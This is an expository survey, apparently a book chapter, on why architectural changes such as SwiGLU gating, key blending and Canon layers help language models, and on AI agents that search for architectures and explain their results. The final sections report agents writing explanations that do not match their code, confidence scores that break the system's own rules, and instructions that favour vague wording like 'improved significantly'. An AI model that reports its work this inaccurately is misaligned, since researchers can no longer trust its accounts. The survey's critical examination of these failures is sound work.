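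For large positive gate scores, SwiGLU is almost exactly a product of two projections. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) suppressed these large gate values in trained text models with 9 and 30 million parameters, and the models got worse. That fits Queiruga's explanation, although a trained network can depend on something it could have been trained without.

### A better-conditioned kernel

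Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, a paper at the conference ICML, explain the gain by faster training. Their argument uses the *neural tangent kernel*. For two inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩,

where f is the network's output, ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the weights, and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that changes the output for x also changes it for x′.

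For n training inputs, the kernel's values form a table with n rows and n columns. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error across the training inputs. With a squared-error loss, each training step multiplies the pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, as with curvature in the discussion of batch normalization. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the learning rate η, and the smallest determines how long the slowest pattern takes to disappear. Their ratio,

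κ = λ_max / λ_min,

is the *condition number*. The loss after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. Reducing that bound to 1 percent takes 44 steps if κ is 10 and 458 if κ is 100.

Lyu and colleagues show that in a wide two-layer network with random weights, gating multiplies each kernel entry by the similarity of the two inputs:

K_gated(x, x′) ≈ K(x, x′) · (x · x′)/d,

where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The output weights show why. The gradient with respect to a unit's output weight is that unit's activation, and ReLU activations are never negative. Even two unrelated inputs therefore have gradients that point partly the same way, with a cosine of 1/π, or 0.32. A gated unit multiplies its ReLU by a value that is negative as often as positive, and the cosine falls to zero. Training on one input then disturbs the others less.

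Their theorem states that the condition number grows as n/d for ReLU and as n/d² for ReGLU. It assumes that the inputs are independent draws from a normal distribution, that there are more inputs (n) than dimensions (d), and that the weights start from a standard random distribution. The more detailed formulas in the appendix, which Lyu and colleagues checked numerically, imply growth as n for ReLU and n/d for ReGLU instead. Gating improves the scaling by a factor of d in both versions. With 10,000 inputs, 100 dimensions and a very wide layer, the appendix formulas give condition numbers of about 17,500 for ReLU and 280 for ReGLU.

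The comparison keeps the gated layer at its full width because the result does not depend on width. Lyu and colleagues also measured the condition number in two real architectures, the image transformer ViT and the language model GPT-2. Gating lowered it in both, as the proposed explanation requires.

The theory also implies that the loss curves cross. The ordinary network has the larger λ_max, so its dominant error pattern disappears quickly and its loss is lower at first. The gated network has the larger λ_min, so its loss is lower later. Suppose, for illustration, that each network starts with two equal errors and a loss of 2, that the eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1 for the ordinary network and 4 and 0.2 for the gated one, and that η is 0.05. After three steps, the loss is 0.99 for the ordinary network and 1.20 for the gated one. After a hundred steps, the losses are 0.37 and 0.13.

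Lyu and colleagues saw this crossing in two-layer networks, both on artificial data and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They describe it both as a consequence of the theory and as a phenomenon to be explained, so it may not count as a novel prediction. The crossing depends on giving both networks the same learning rate, and it became less visible at higher rates. If the learning rates were tuned separately, the gated network could take longer steps because its λ_max is smaller, and the ordinary network might never lead.

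Finally, Lyu and colleagues split the loss on new data into the training loss and the remainder, called the *generalization gap*. At the same training loss, gated and ungated versions of ViT and GPT-2 had similar gaps, and a statistical test found no significant difference. Changing the optimizer affected the gap more. They conclude that gating mainly speeds up optimization. The result is evidence against a large reduction in overfitting, but a layer that could represent more functions would also lower the training loss without necessarily changing the gap. The result therefore doesn't favour their explanation over Queiruga's.

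The analysis requires the kernel to stay nearly constant during training, which happens in extremely wide networks whose weights hardly move. Language models instead learn by changing their internal features, use a different loss and usually train with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. The analysis also relies on normally distributed inputs. If the inputs to a real layer mostly pointed in similar directions, x · x′/d would be close to 1 and gating would barely change the kernel.

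### An experiment on which they disagree

The two explanations are compatible, since a layer could both represent more at a given size and learn faster. To test them against each other, an experimenter has to change one proposed cause while leaving the other alone, which is simple to do with ReLU layers.

Squaring the output of a ReLU gives an ungated two-matrix layer whose units are pieces of parabolas. In one dimension, its error can also fall as the inverse cube of its size, so by Queiruga's argument it should share gating's advantage. But its activations are still never negative, so the gradients of unrelated inputs overlap. Their cosine for the output weights is the square of the average activation divided by the average squared activation, or 0.25/1.5 ≈ 0.17.

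By contrast, subtracting the average from each hidden activation removes the overlap without changing which functions the layer can represent. It only shifts the layer's output by a constant, which an output bias (a learned number added to each output) can cancel.

| Feed-forward layer | Shape of the pieces | Cosine for unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Straight | 0.32 |
| ReLU minus its average | Straight | 0 |
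| Squared ReLU | Quadratic | 0.17 |
| Squared ReLU minus its average | Quadratic | 0 |

If quadratic pieces cause the gain, the two squared layers should beat the other two, their lead should grow with model size, and subtracting the average should make no difference. If conditioning causes it, subtracting the average should lower the loss whether or not the ReLU is squared, and the lead should shrink in very long runs as the slower networks catch up. A fifth network could use a ReGLU layer with the same number of parameters. If it still beat the other four, gating must do something that neither explanation covers.

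The test would need several model sizes and a separately tuned learning rate for each design, since conditioning changes the best rate. Experimenters would also have to check that the average they subtract stays accurate during training. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on language models, but some results cover parts of it.

### What language models have shown so far

The closest comparison comes from Nvidia. *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) compared squared ReLU and SwiGLU in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using equal parameter counts and computation for the two versions. SwiGLU had the lower loss at all six sizes. From the smallest size to the largest, its lead grew from 0.42 to 0.99 percent in training loss and from 0.38 to 0.82 percent in loss on new text.

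Both layers are roughly quadratic when their units are active, so gating must provide something besides quadratic pieces. Conditioning would explain the difference, but these models also keep their weights and activations at a fixed length, which changes how they train. The larger models were also trained on more text, so the growing lead could come from size or longer training.

There is also a third explanation that fits. Arefin, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *CP-MLPs*, point out that a squared unit multiplies a projection by itself, whereas a gated unit can multiply two different ones. Suppose that a layer needs the product of two activations, a and b. A bilinear unit computes ab directly. Squares need two units, because

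ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4,

and squared ReLUs need four, since each covers only half of a parabola. Like Queiruga's, this explanation concerns what a layer can represent at a given size, but it doesn't need piecewise curves and it applies to the bilinear variant. Arefin and colleagues do not claim that gating is always better. If the task calls for squares, a squared unit is the cheaper choice. They also found the gated advantage in some trained networks with matched parameters.

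SwiGLU's lead over squared ReLU may not hold for small models. In *ParGLU*, Ge (2026) trained language models with 75 million parameters and many small feed-forward layers. In single runs with the same seed, squared ReLU reached a loss of 3.048 and SwiGLU reached 3.064. With two other seeds, SwiGLU reached 3.049 and 3.038, so the comparison shows no clear winner.

Ge did better by splitting each layer between the two designs, which lowered the loss by 0.020 on average over three seeds, and by 0.025 in a model twice as large. The proposed reason is that both halves are quadratic near zero. Replacing the squared ReLU with GELU, which isn't quadratic near zero, raised the loss from 3.024 to 3.041, but that test used only the seed on which the split layer's advantage had been largest. Ge tried the idea because a graphics card was idle, and admits to still not quite understanding why it works.

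Gundlach and colleagues provide a harder test of Queiruga's claim about scaling. They fitted the loss above its floor to a power of computation and found an exponent of −0.089 for an older transformer with GELU and −0.093 for a newer one with SwiGLU. In a common formula for language models, the loss falls with size to the power 0.34 and with data to the power 0.28. If gating raised the exponent for size by half, as slopes of −2 and −3 would suggest, the exponent for computation would rise by about 18 percent. The measured rise is under 5 percent, and the two transformers also differed in three other ways. SwiGLU alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.17. These networks were small, so a change could still appear at larger scale.

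In Shazeer's short runs, SwiGLU led ReLU by 0.053, and after eight times as many steps it led by 0.041. An advantage in what the layer can represent should grow with training, while an advantage from faster learning should shrink, so the narrower gap slightly favours conditioning as the explanation. The evidence is weak because the runs cover only two training lengths.

Queiruga warns that the effect "may not dominate in large models on real-world datasets". The cube law is well established for small layers and smooth curves, but for language models it is still a hypothesis with some evidence against it. The conditioning explanation has more support there, because Lyu and colleagues measured the change in conditioning in GPT-2. But nobody has yet shown that the gain depends on that change, and they leave training outside the kernel approximation to future work. Both derivations also assume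 a ReLU gate, so neither explains why GEGLU and SwiGLU did better than ReGLU in Shazeer's table.

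## Induction heads and recall: when the explanation came before the modification

In most of the cases so far, researchers found a gain and then looked for its cause. Queiruga's Gated Quadratic Unit, designed from a theory, was an exception, and induction heads are a more thoroughly tested one. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic worked out how small transformers continue a pattern from earlier in a text, then used that explanation to predict what a change to the architecture would do.

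### How a transformer continues a pattern

Suppose that a text contains token A followed by token B, and that A appears again later. B is then a good guess for the next token, even if the model never saw the pair in training. An *induction head* is an attention head that makes this guess, with help from a head in an earlier layer:

1. At the position of B, the earlier head attends to the token just before it and copies information about A into B's activations.
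2. At the second A, the induction head produces a query that matches any token preceded by A.
3. B's key now contains that information, so the head attends to B.
4. The head passes on B's value, which raises the probability that the model predicts B.

This normally takes two layers because an attention score compares one token's query with another token's key. In the first layer, B's key depends only on B and its position, so nothing marks it as the token that followed A. Attending to the first A instead would not help, because its activations are computed without access to later tokens and so contain no information about B.

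*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer needs to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this task. Allen-Zhu found a smaller gap in a copying test with 500 tokens, where a one-layer transformer needed activations at least 128 numbers long and a two-layer one succeeded with 16.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested what each layer contributes in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Accuracy jumped to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed in the second layer. The experimenters then removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output but kept everything it supplied to the second layer's heads. Accuracy was still 99.98 percent, so the first layer's heads mattered only for what they passed to the second. The theory has also become more exact. *On the Emergence of Induction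 Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed for a simplified transformer that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length.

### Blending the keys

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines whether induction heads explain *in-context learning*, a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions. The researchers measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In most of their 34 transformers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th token, on average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither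 induction heads nor much in-context learning.

Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They replaced each token's key with a blend of its own key and the previous token's:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where s is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each head. If s is small, B's key consists mostly of A's, and the earlier head is no longer necessary.

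For example, suppose that s is 0.1 and that A's query scores 10 against A's original key and 0 against any other. In a text of 100 tokens, with A and B somewhere in the middle and A again at the end, B's blended key scores 9. The blended keys of the two As score only 1. After the softmax, B receives

e⁹ / (e⁹ + 2e + 97) ≈ 0.99

of the attention. Without blending, the two As would score 10 and B would score 0.

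If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, blending the keys should make the sudden improvement appear in one-layer models, and might make it come earlier in deeper ones. If they are only one of several important sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models with blended keys acquired in-context learning, and that models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than they had without blending.

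This is a novel prediction, because the group had described the mechanism in earlier work on models without blended keys. It could also have failed. But the experiment doesn't completely isolate induction, because blending also lets a head use pairs of neighbouring tokens in other ways. A useful control would blend the values instead of the keys. That adds the same amount of local information, but a head that attended to A would retrieve the token before A rather than the one after it. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) later made blending a permanent part of the architecture for both keys and values, so testing key blending and value blending separately would provide this control.

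Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence.

| Claim | Small models with only attention layers | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The strong grades come from ablations. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their largest models, and they graded the blended-key experiment as weak evidence about those models. For large models, they relied partly on examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random sequences also matched words across English, French and German. The researchers took these examples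 to show only that induction heads could do more than literal copying.

### Which heads learn from examples

People often use "in-context learning" to mean something more specific than Olsson and colleagues did: learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested which heads this depends on in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. (Steinhardt also co-wrote the 2018 essay on speculation in machine learning papers.)

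They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose outputs represent the task. To find the function vector heads, they gave a model examples with the answers shuffled so that it could not infer the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

The two groups of heads barely overlap. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 percent on both measures. But the scores are correlated, and function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95 percent of all heads. Removing the strongest induction heads could therefore also remove some function vector heads, and researchers could then mistakenly attribute all the damage to the loss of induction heads.

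Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads, and the other way round. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. When measured by the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew.

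These results undermine the claim that induction heads are the main mechanism by which a large model learns a task from examples. They don't contradict the blended-key result, which used a different measure and was most convincing in small models.

Induction heads could still matter during training. They appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Accuracy on the example tasks started to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many heads that became function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and none changed the other way. Suppressing induction heads throughout training could test whether this first stage was necessary, which removing heads from a finished model can't do. Yin and Steinhardt suggest an experiment of this kind.

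Induction heads do not all behave alike. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) found that when A had been followed by several different tokens, induction heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters used different strategies for choosing among them, depending on the context.

### A recall test that misled designers

Copying what followed an earlier token is a form of *associative recall*, and researchers have used it to test replacements for attention that need less compute. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text length. *Gated convolutions* avoid this quadratic growth. A convolution adds up earlier activations with weights that depend on how far back they are, and a gate multiplies the result by another function of the input.

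Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models with attention or convolutions to find out where the convolutional models fell behind. They found that 82 percent of the average gap between the two kinds of model came from tokens that completed a pair already seen in the same text but rare in the training data. For example, after "Tim Rice" has appeared once, a model can predict "Rice" when "Tim" appears again. These tokens made up 6.4 percent of the text.

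Hyena, one of the gated convolutions, had a loss of 1.61 on these tokens with 158 million parameters, compared with 0.77 for an attention model with 125 million. These tokens are 6.4 percent of the total, so the difference of 0.84 adds 0.054 to the average loss, which is the whole gap between the two models. Hyena did slightly better on the other tokens. Even with 1.4 billion parameters, it was worse at recall than an attention model with 70 million.

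This was surprising because gated convolutions had solved the standard artificial recall test perfectly, and designers had used such tests to develop them. In that test, the network reads a list of pairs that always ends with a single query, and there are fewer than 50 different tokens. In real text, a model has to recall many things at unpredictable positions, with a vocabulary of thousands of tokens.

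Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test with many queries and 8,192 different tokens. Two-layer attention models solved it with activations 64 numbers long at every input length tested, from 64 to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions exceeded 90 percent accuracy only when their activations were at least as long as the input. This is because a convolution uses the same weights for every text, while the distance back to the relevant token varies. Attention finds the token by its content.

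They tested this explanation by adding attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution and varying which tokens could use it.

| Network, 125 to 168 million parameters | Loss on all tokens | Loss on recall tokens | Loss on other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 |
| Gated convolution only | 2.56 | 2.16 | 2.59 |
| With attention for random tokens | 2.50 | 1.67 | 2.55 |
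| With attention for tokens seen earlier in the text | 2.40 | 0.99 | 2.50 |
| With attention for all tokens | 2.26 | 0.70 | 2.38 |

The random version is a good control because it has the same number of parameters as the version that gives attention only to repeated tokens. Attention for repeated tokens closed 84 percent of the gap on recall tokens, while attention for random tokens closed 35 percent. In networks about twice as large, attention for random tokens did worse overall than no attention, so the control may exaggerate the benefit of choosing the right tokens at that size.

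The last row shows that recall of repeated pairs isn't the only reason attention helps. Giving attention to every token also lowered the loss on the other tokens, from 2.50 to 2.38. Some of this improvement may be recall that the rule missed, because Arora and colleagues note that a model may need to match synonyms as well as identical words.

### Five tasks for Canon layers

Allen-Zhu approached the same problem differently, by helping attention pass information between neighbouring tokens. An induction circuit uses a whole attention head to copy information from one token to the next, which Allen-Zhu compares to shooting a bird with a cannon. Canon layers do this directly by mixing the activations of the three previous tokens into those of the current one. They can go before or inside the attention and feed-forward layers. A Canon layer that acted only on the keys and reached back one token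 would closely resemble Olsson and colleagues' blending. With Canon layers, a one-layer transformer passed the 500-token copying test with activations only 16 numbers long.

The design also drew on several earlier networks that contained short convolutions, and on Allen-Zhu's observation that simply averaging recent tokens worked well on artificial grammars. Allen-Zhu added a residual connection, more places to put the convolution, and a set of artificial tasks for testing it.

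| Task | What the network has to do | Improvement with Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow up to 16 links through a shuffled list | 2 to 4 times as many links |
| Brevo | List everything that an item depends on, in order | Graphs about 30% larger |
| Capo | Remember facts from invented biographies, each seen 100 times | 10 to 15% more stored per parameter |
| Mano | Do arithmetic modulo 23 with up to 16 operations | Expressions about 30% longer |
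| Lano | Produce valid sentences in an artificial grammar | Grammars roughly twice as hard |

The networks for most tasks had 8 or 12 layers, with activations 512 or 768 numbers long. On one version of Depo, the ordinary transformer scored close to zero when following four links, but with Canon layers it scored over 50 percent when following eight. The differences are far larger than the point or two that usually separates designs on standard benchmarks, so seed noise is much less likely to hide them.

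### A good design with the wrong explanation

Associative recall motivated Canon layers but can't explain these results. With Canon layers, a single recall takes one attention layer instead of two, which saves at most one layer. Saving one layer is much too little to multiply the number of links a 12-layer network can follow.

Allen-Zhu tested a related explanation, that Canon layers mainly help at the start of the network by joining names that span several tokens. Putting them only in the first block recovered only a small part of the gain. In some comparisons, networks with and without Canon layers learned to follow one link equally fast, and Canon layers helped only with two or more. If they helped by making recall easier, they should have helped with one link too.

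In the latest version of the paper, Allen-Zhu proposes a different reason. A network learns to follow one link, then two, then three, and each new stage requires small corrections to what earlier layers compute at earlier tokens. Residual connections carry the training signal for these corrections back to earlier layers. Canon layers also carry it back to earlier tokens, even before attention has learned which tokens are relevant.

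This explanation is post hoc, and the learning curves that support it also helped prompt it. One could test it by leaving the Canon layers' calculations unchanged but blocking the gradient that passes through them to earlier tokens. If Allen-Zhu is right, most of the gain on long chains should disappear. Canon layers with fixed random weights also gave large gains, so an explanation of those gains can't require the network to learn a particular way of mixing neighbouring tokens.

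### From artificial tasks to a trillion tokens

The artificial tasks led to several predictions about ordinary language models, which Allen-Zhu compared with the results of large training runs. These included runs of *linear models*, which summarize the text in a memory of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier token.

| Finding on artificial tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
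|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matches a more complex one | Differences within the noise | Yes, on average benchmark scores |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving facts from a text | Yes, but less clearly | Yes |
| Transformers learn to combine facts faster than linear models | All near chance | Nearly all near chance |

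Canon layers reduce the training that transformers need by enough to matter in practice. An 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers matched the ordinary network's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after about 28 percent fewer training tokens. In smaller models, the saving was 25 to 37 percent. The original code made each training step about 13 percent slower, which would reduce the time saved to about 20 percent. Newer code makes each step only 2 to 3 percent slower.

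The second prediction concerns gated linear attention, which adds new information to a fading memory, and Gated DeltaNet, which checks what the memory already holds and writes only a correction. At 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet averaged 58.0 across 13 benchmarks and gated linear attention averaged 56.9. With extra Canon layers, gated linear attention scored 59.7 and Gated DeltaNet 59.4. At 8 billion parameters, adding Canon layers narrowed the gap from 0.4 points to 0.2. Without repeated seeds, the benchmark scores alone would be weak evidence, but the two models' training losses also became nearly identical.

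Allen-Zhu concludes that much of the benefit of Gated DeltaNet's correction rule may come from mixing nearby tokens. If so, the rule got credit in earlier comparisons for a benefit that a much simpler part could provide, as happened with HRM's two modules. This result is less clearly a prediction, though, because Allen-Zhu added the artificial tests of Gated DeltaNet in a later version of the first paper, and the current version already mentions preliminary results from large runs.

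The third finding matches what Arora and colleagues found. Allen-Zhu gave each model five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for one of the years. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers answered at least 99.5 percent correctly, while linear models scored between 72 and 98 percent. A popular test that hides one conspicuous sentence in a long text did not reveal the problem, because every model scored at least 99.4 percent at that length.

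A 1.3-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers and reduced rotary position encoding scored 93.1 percent on retrieval with 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, compared with 39.8 percent for the unmodified model. The Canon layers may not account for all of this gain, because the prompts could exceed the longest text the model had trained on, and reducing rotary position encoding itself helps with longer texts.

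### What artificial tasks can prove

The large runs confirm that Canon layers bring a gain, but they don't confirm the most striking result on artificial tasks, that the layers let a model follow several times as many links. Allen-Zhu tested this with a short puzzle that gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years is right 33 percent of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did noticeably better, at about 50 percent, and most of that advantage vanished when the puzzle was mixed with 500 tokens of other text.

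Allen-Zhu thinks ordinary training text contains too few examples of this skill for any architecture to learn it well, so the large runs can't compare architectures on it. That is plausible, but it also protects the artificial tasks from refutation, because a large run that agrees with them counts as confirmation while one that finds no difference is dismissed as not sensitive enough. A fairer test would be to add such puzzles to the training text of large models with and without Canon layers, and check whether the models with Canon layers learn to solve them sooner.

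The choice of tasks can also favour a design. Allen-Zhu developed Canon layers on the same five tasks that showed their benefits, just as earlier designers had developed gated convolutions using a recall test that proved too easy. Using five different tasks reduces this risk, and so does the fact that large training runs on ordinary text agreed with the results.

But Allen-Zhu chose tasks that networks must solve without writing down intermediate steps. Many current models write out their reasoning, and Allen-Zhu notes that this would turn a long chain in Depo into a series of single links. Canon layers sometimes made no difference on single links. Their advantage on long chains may therefore matter less in practice than the Depo results suggest, even if the explanation based on faster learning is correct.

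Some much larger models now contain similar layers. Raschka notes that Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, has short convolutions in every block. This shows that the layers are practical at that size, but measuring how much they help there would require a matched model without them.

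## Architecture search by AI agents that write their own explanations

Language models can now propose and explain far more architectural changes than people can. *NADER* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system in which one agent (a language model with a fixed role) wrote down lessons from past successes and failures, and another consulted them before changing a network. ASI-Arch, released in July 2025, did this on a larger scale, running 1,773 experiments. One of its agents wrote an explanation of each result to inform later designs.

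### What the search found

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses ASI-Arch, a system of AI agents, to try to improve DeltaNet, a linear model with the same correction rule as Gated DeltaNet. One agent proposes a design and writes the code, a second trains the network and fixes errors, and a third analyzes the results.

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs |
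|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 tried, 1,350 passed |
| Verification | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 tried, 105 passed |
| Final comparison | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 tried |

The best of the five finalists averaged 52.01 percent on 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.38 for Mamba2, a strong human design, and 51.04 for DeltaNet. The finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.07 to 0.97 points.

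The best finalist gained 1.52 points on the eight benchmarks that had guided the search but only 0.25 on the six that had not, as one would expect if selection among many runs had inflated the larger figure. Still, four of the five finalists did at least slightly better than DeltaNet on those six. DeltaNet was not a fully matched control, because the finalists trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory.

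### How the agents produce an explanation

Xu and colleagues published the agents' instructions, which require the proposing agent to write its code before giving its motivation. After the network is trained, the analyzing agent receives the scores, the code, the motivation and the results of related designs. It is instructed to give "mechanistic explanations" supported by specific pieces of code and mathematical reasoning, and to identify the precise mechanism behind both improvements and declines. It is also instructed to admit failures and avoid speculation without evidence.

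Many differences between scores at the exploration stage are due to chance, so there is no mechanism to find. Each benchmark has only 500 questions, so an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 points. The instructions list reference scores for WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers per question, where guessing would give 50 percent. DeltaNet scored 50.4 percent and Gated DeltaNet 45.6. An agent that has to explain every decline could easily write a convincing account of how gating harms the understanding of pronouns. The instructions also recommend phrases such as "improved significantly" in place of the scores, which makes it harder for a later reader to notice that a difference was small.

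Xu and colleagues argue that the analyzing agent can approximate an ablation by comparing designs that differ in only a few components, without extra controlled runs. But the proposing agent is told to make bold changes instead of small adjustments, so a design will often differ from its parent in several ways at once.

The analyses then enter a shared memory. For each new design, the proposing agent receives summaries of a parent design, drawn from the ten best so far, and of four others from the next forty. The shortcomings listed in an analysis are also used as a search query to retrieve three ideas from a collection based on about 100 research papers. A wrong diagnosis can therefore mislead the agent directly and also cause the search to return the wrong research.

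### Whether the explanations are true or only useful

Some of the paper's evidence suggests that the analyses help the search. A language model traced the origin of each component and attributed to past experiments 38.2 percent of the ideas in all designs and 44.8 percent of those in the best 105. But later designs had more analyses to draw on and better parents to copy, so the share could be higher in the best designs even if the analyses didn't help.

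Xu and colleagues also observe that the best designs rely heavily on gates and convolutions. This is weak evidence that those components caused the gains, because the designs descend from one another. Of the best designs found after the first 900 experiments, about 78 percent had a parent from the first 900. If a successful early design contained a useless component, its descendants could inherit it, making it common among the best designs.

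In a stronger test, the system condensed the 105 designs into rules about routing, gating and stability, then applied them to three other linear models with 340 million parameters. Average accuracy rose by 0.35 points for Mamba2, 0.14 for HGRN2 and 2.05 for gated linear attention. The test comes close to a novel prediction, since the rules came from DeltaNet alone. But Canon layers, which are short convolutions, improved gated linear attention on their own. If the new version also contained extra convolutions, its gain could be due to them rather than to the rules about routing. A useful control would be variants that the same agents wrote without the rules.

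Members of the same group later compared a system with and without its analyzing agent (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026, *ASI-Evolve*). The task was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. They report that the system improved faster and reached higher final scores with the analyses. Scores on this problem are exact, so the agent had no seed noise to explain. The ablation also doesn't test whether false analyses would have helped just as much.

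### Hypotheses with a prediction and a confidence score

HypoExplore, an April 2026 system that designs image classifiers, requires its agents to commit themselves in advance. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition*. Each hypothesis names an architectural choice, the networks it applies to, the predicted effect, the mechanism and a result that would disprove it. It also has a confidence c, which normally starts at 0.5. After each relevant experiment, the system changes c as follows:

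c ← c + 0.2·w·(1 − c) if the evidence supports the hypothesis, and c ← c − 0.2·w·c if it contradicts it.

Here w is the strength of the evidence, from 0 to 1. One strong supporting result raises the confidence from 0.5 to 0.6, and three raise it to 0.744.

Language models decide what counts as support and how strong it is, after seeing the results. Of 117 hypotheses, 19 ended as confirmed and 3 as refuted, while 95 remained uncertain. The confidence scores don't always follow the published rules. One hypothesis has a confidence of 0.83 after three supporting results, but the rules can't produce that score from a start of 0.5. Koo and colleagues also list the hypothesis behind their best network as confirmed, although its confidence of 0.601 is below their threshold of 0.7. Three results support that hypothesis and two count against it.

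Ablations suggest that keeping this record improves the search. Every version started from the same five networks, the best of which classified 81.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. After 50 rounds, the full system reached 94.11 percent. Without hypotheses, the search improved faster at first but stalled well below that level. Versions without the agents that analyze results, or without the procedure for choosing which hypothesis to test, also finished with lower accuracy than the full system.

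The comparison shows one search per version, and luck can strongly affect a single search. Most of the full system's improvement came between rounds 15 and 18, when its best accuracy jumped from 81.28 to 93.57 percent. In another search with a different language model, a single step raised one branch from 28.3 to 94.9 percent. It would take several searches per version to separate the effect of the record from the timing of such jumps.

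The predictions are more informative because the agents recorded them before training. Koo and colleagues checked whether each hypothesis had correctly predicted if the new network would do better or worse than its parent.

| Confidence before the experiment | Number of predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 24 | 58% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 109 | 65% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 30 | 80% |

The paper compares these figures with 50 percent, but most new networks were better than their parents. Elsewhere in the paper, accuracy improved in about 62 percent of the cases in which the system applied a hypothesis, so always predicting an improvement would be right about 62 percent of the time. Only the most confident predictions clearly did better, with 24 correct out of 30. If the predictions were independent, a success rate of 62 percent would produce a result at least that good about 3 percent of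 the time. This is some evidence that the confidence scores help predict whether a change will improve accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the proposed mechanism is right.

### An explanation that doesn't match the code

Koo and colleagues also printed the best network's code beside the explanation an agent wrote for it. According to the explanation, the network treats parts of the image as interacting particles, separates coarse shapes from fine textures, and uses gates to control how information spreads. It also has a few "global shape tokens", which are supposed to collect information from the whole image and send it back to every position.

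The code defines a small residual network, similar to those of He and colleagues, with an extra module for the global tokens. It contains no particles, no separation of shapes from textures and no such gates. The settings file still includes options for some of these missing parts, but the code never reads them.

Even the extra module does not work as described. In the middle of the network, it compares each position with two learned vectors and adds a transformed copy of the closer one. In the last stage it has only one vector, so it adds the same numbers at every position. It never collects information from the image or passes any between positions.

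The parent network had scored about 57 percent, and the new network scored 94.11 percent. The simplest explanation for the rise is that the new network is an ordinary residual network, a type that does well on CIFAR-10. Koo and colleagues report 95.4 percent for ResNet-18, which has 13 times as many parameters as the new network. Training the new network without the extra module would test this explanation directly.

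The hypothesis about global tokens did include a sensible condition for rejecting it, which required a comparison with matched parameters and computation. A comparison with the parent can't meet that requirement if the whole backbone changes too. ASI-Arch has some protection against mismatches between design and code, because the same agent writes both in one pass and the analyzing agent has to look for gaps between them.

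### Shuffled and deliberately false explanations

An experimenter can test whether a search needs true explanations by replacing them and seeing what changes. Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, did this for a word game in which the player guesses a hidden word and learns each guess's exact rank by similarity. Language models with 12 to 14 billion parameters proposed words and gave a reason for each, and the search passed the reason on to the model when it asked for a variation. Pan and colleagues replayed 754 of these steps with the genuine reason, an unrelated one, filler text of the same length, or no reason, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

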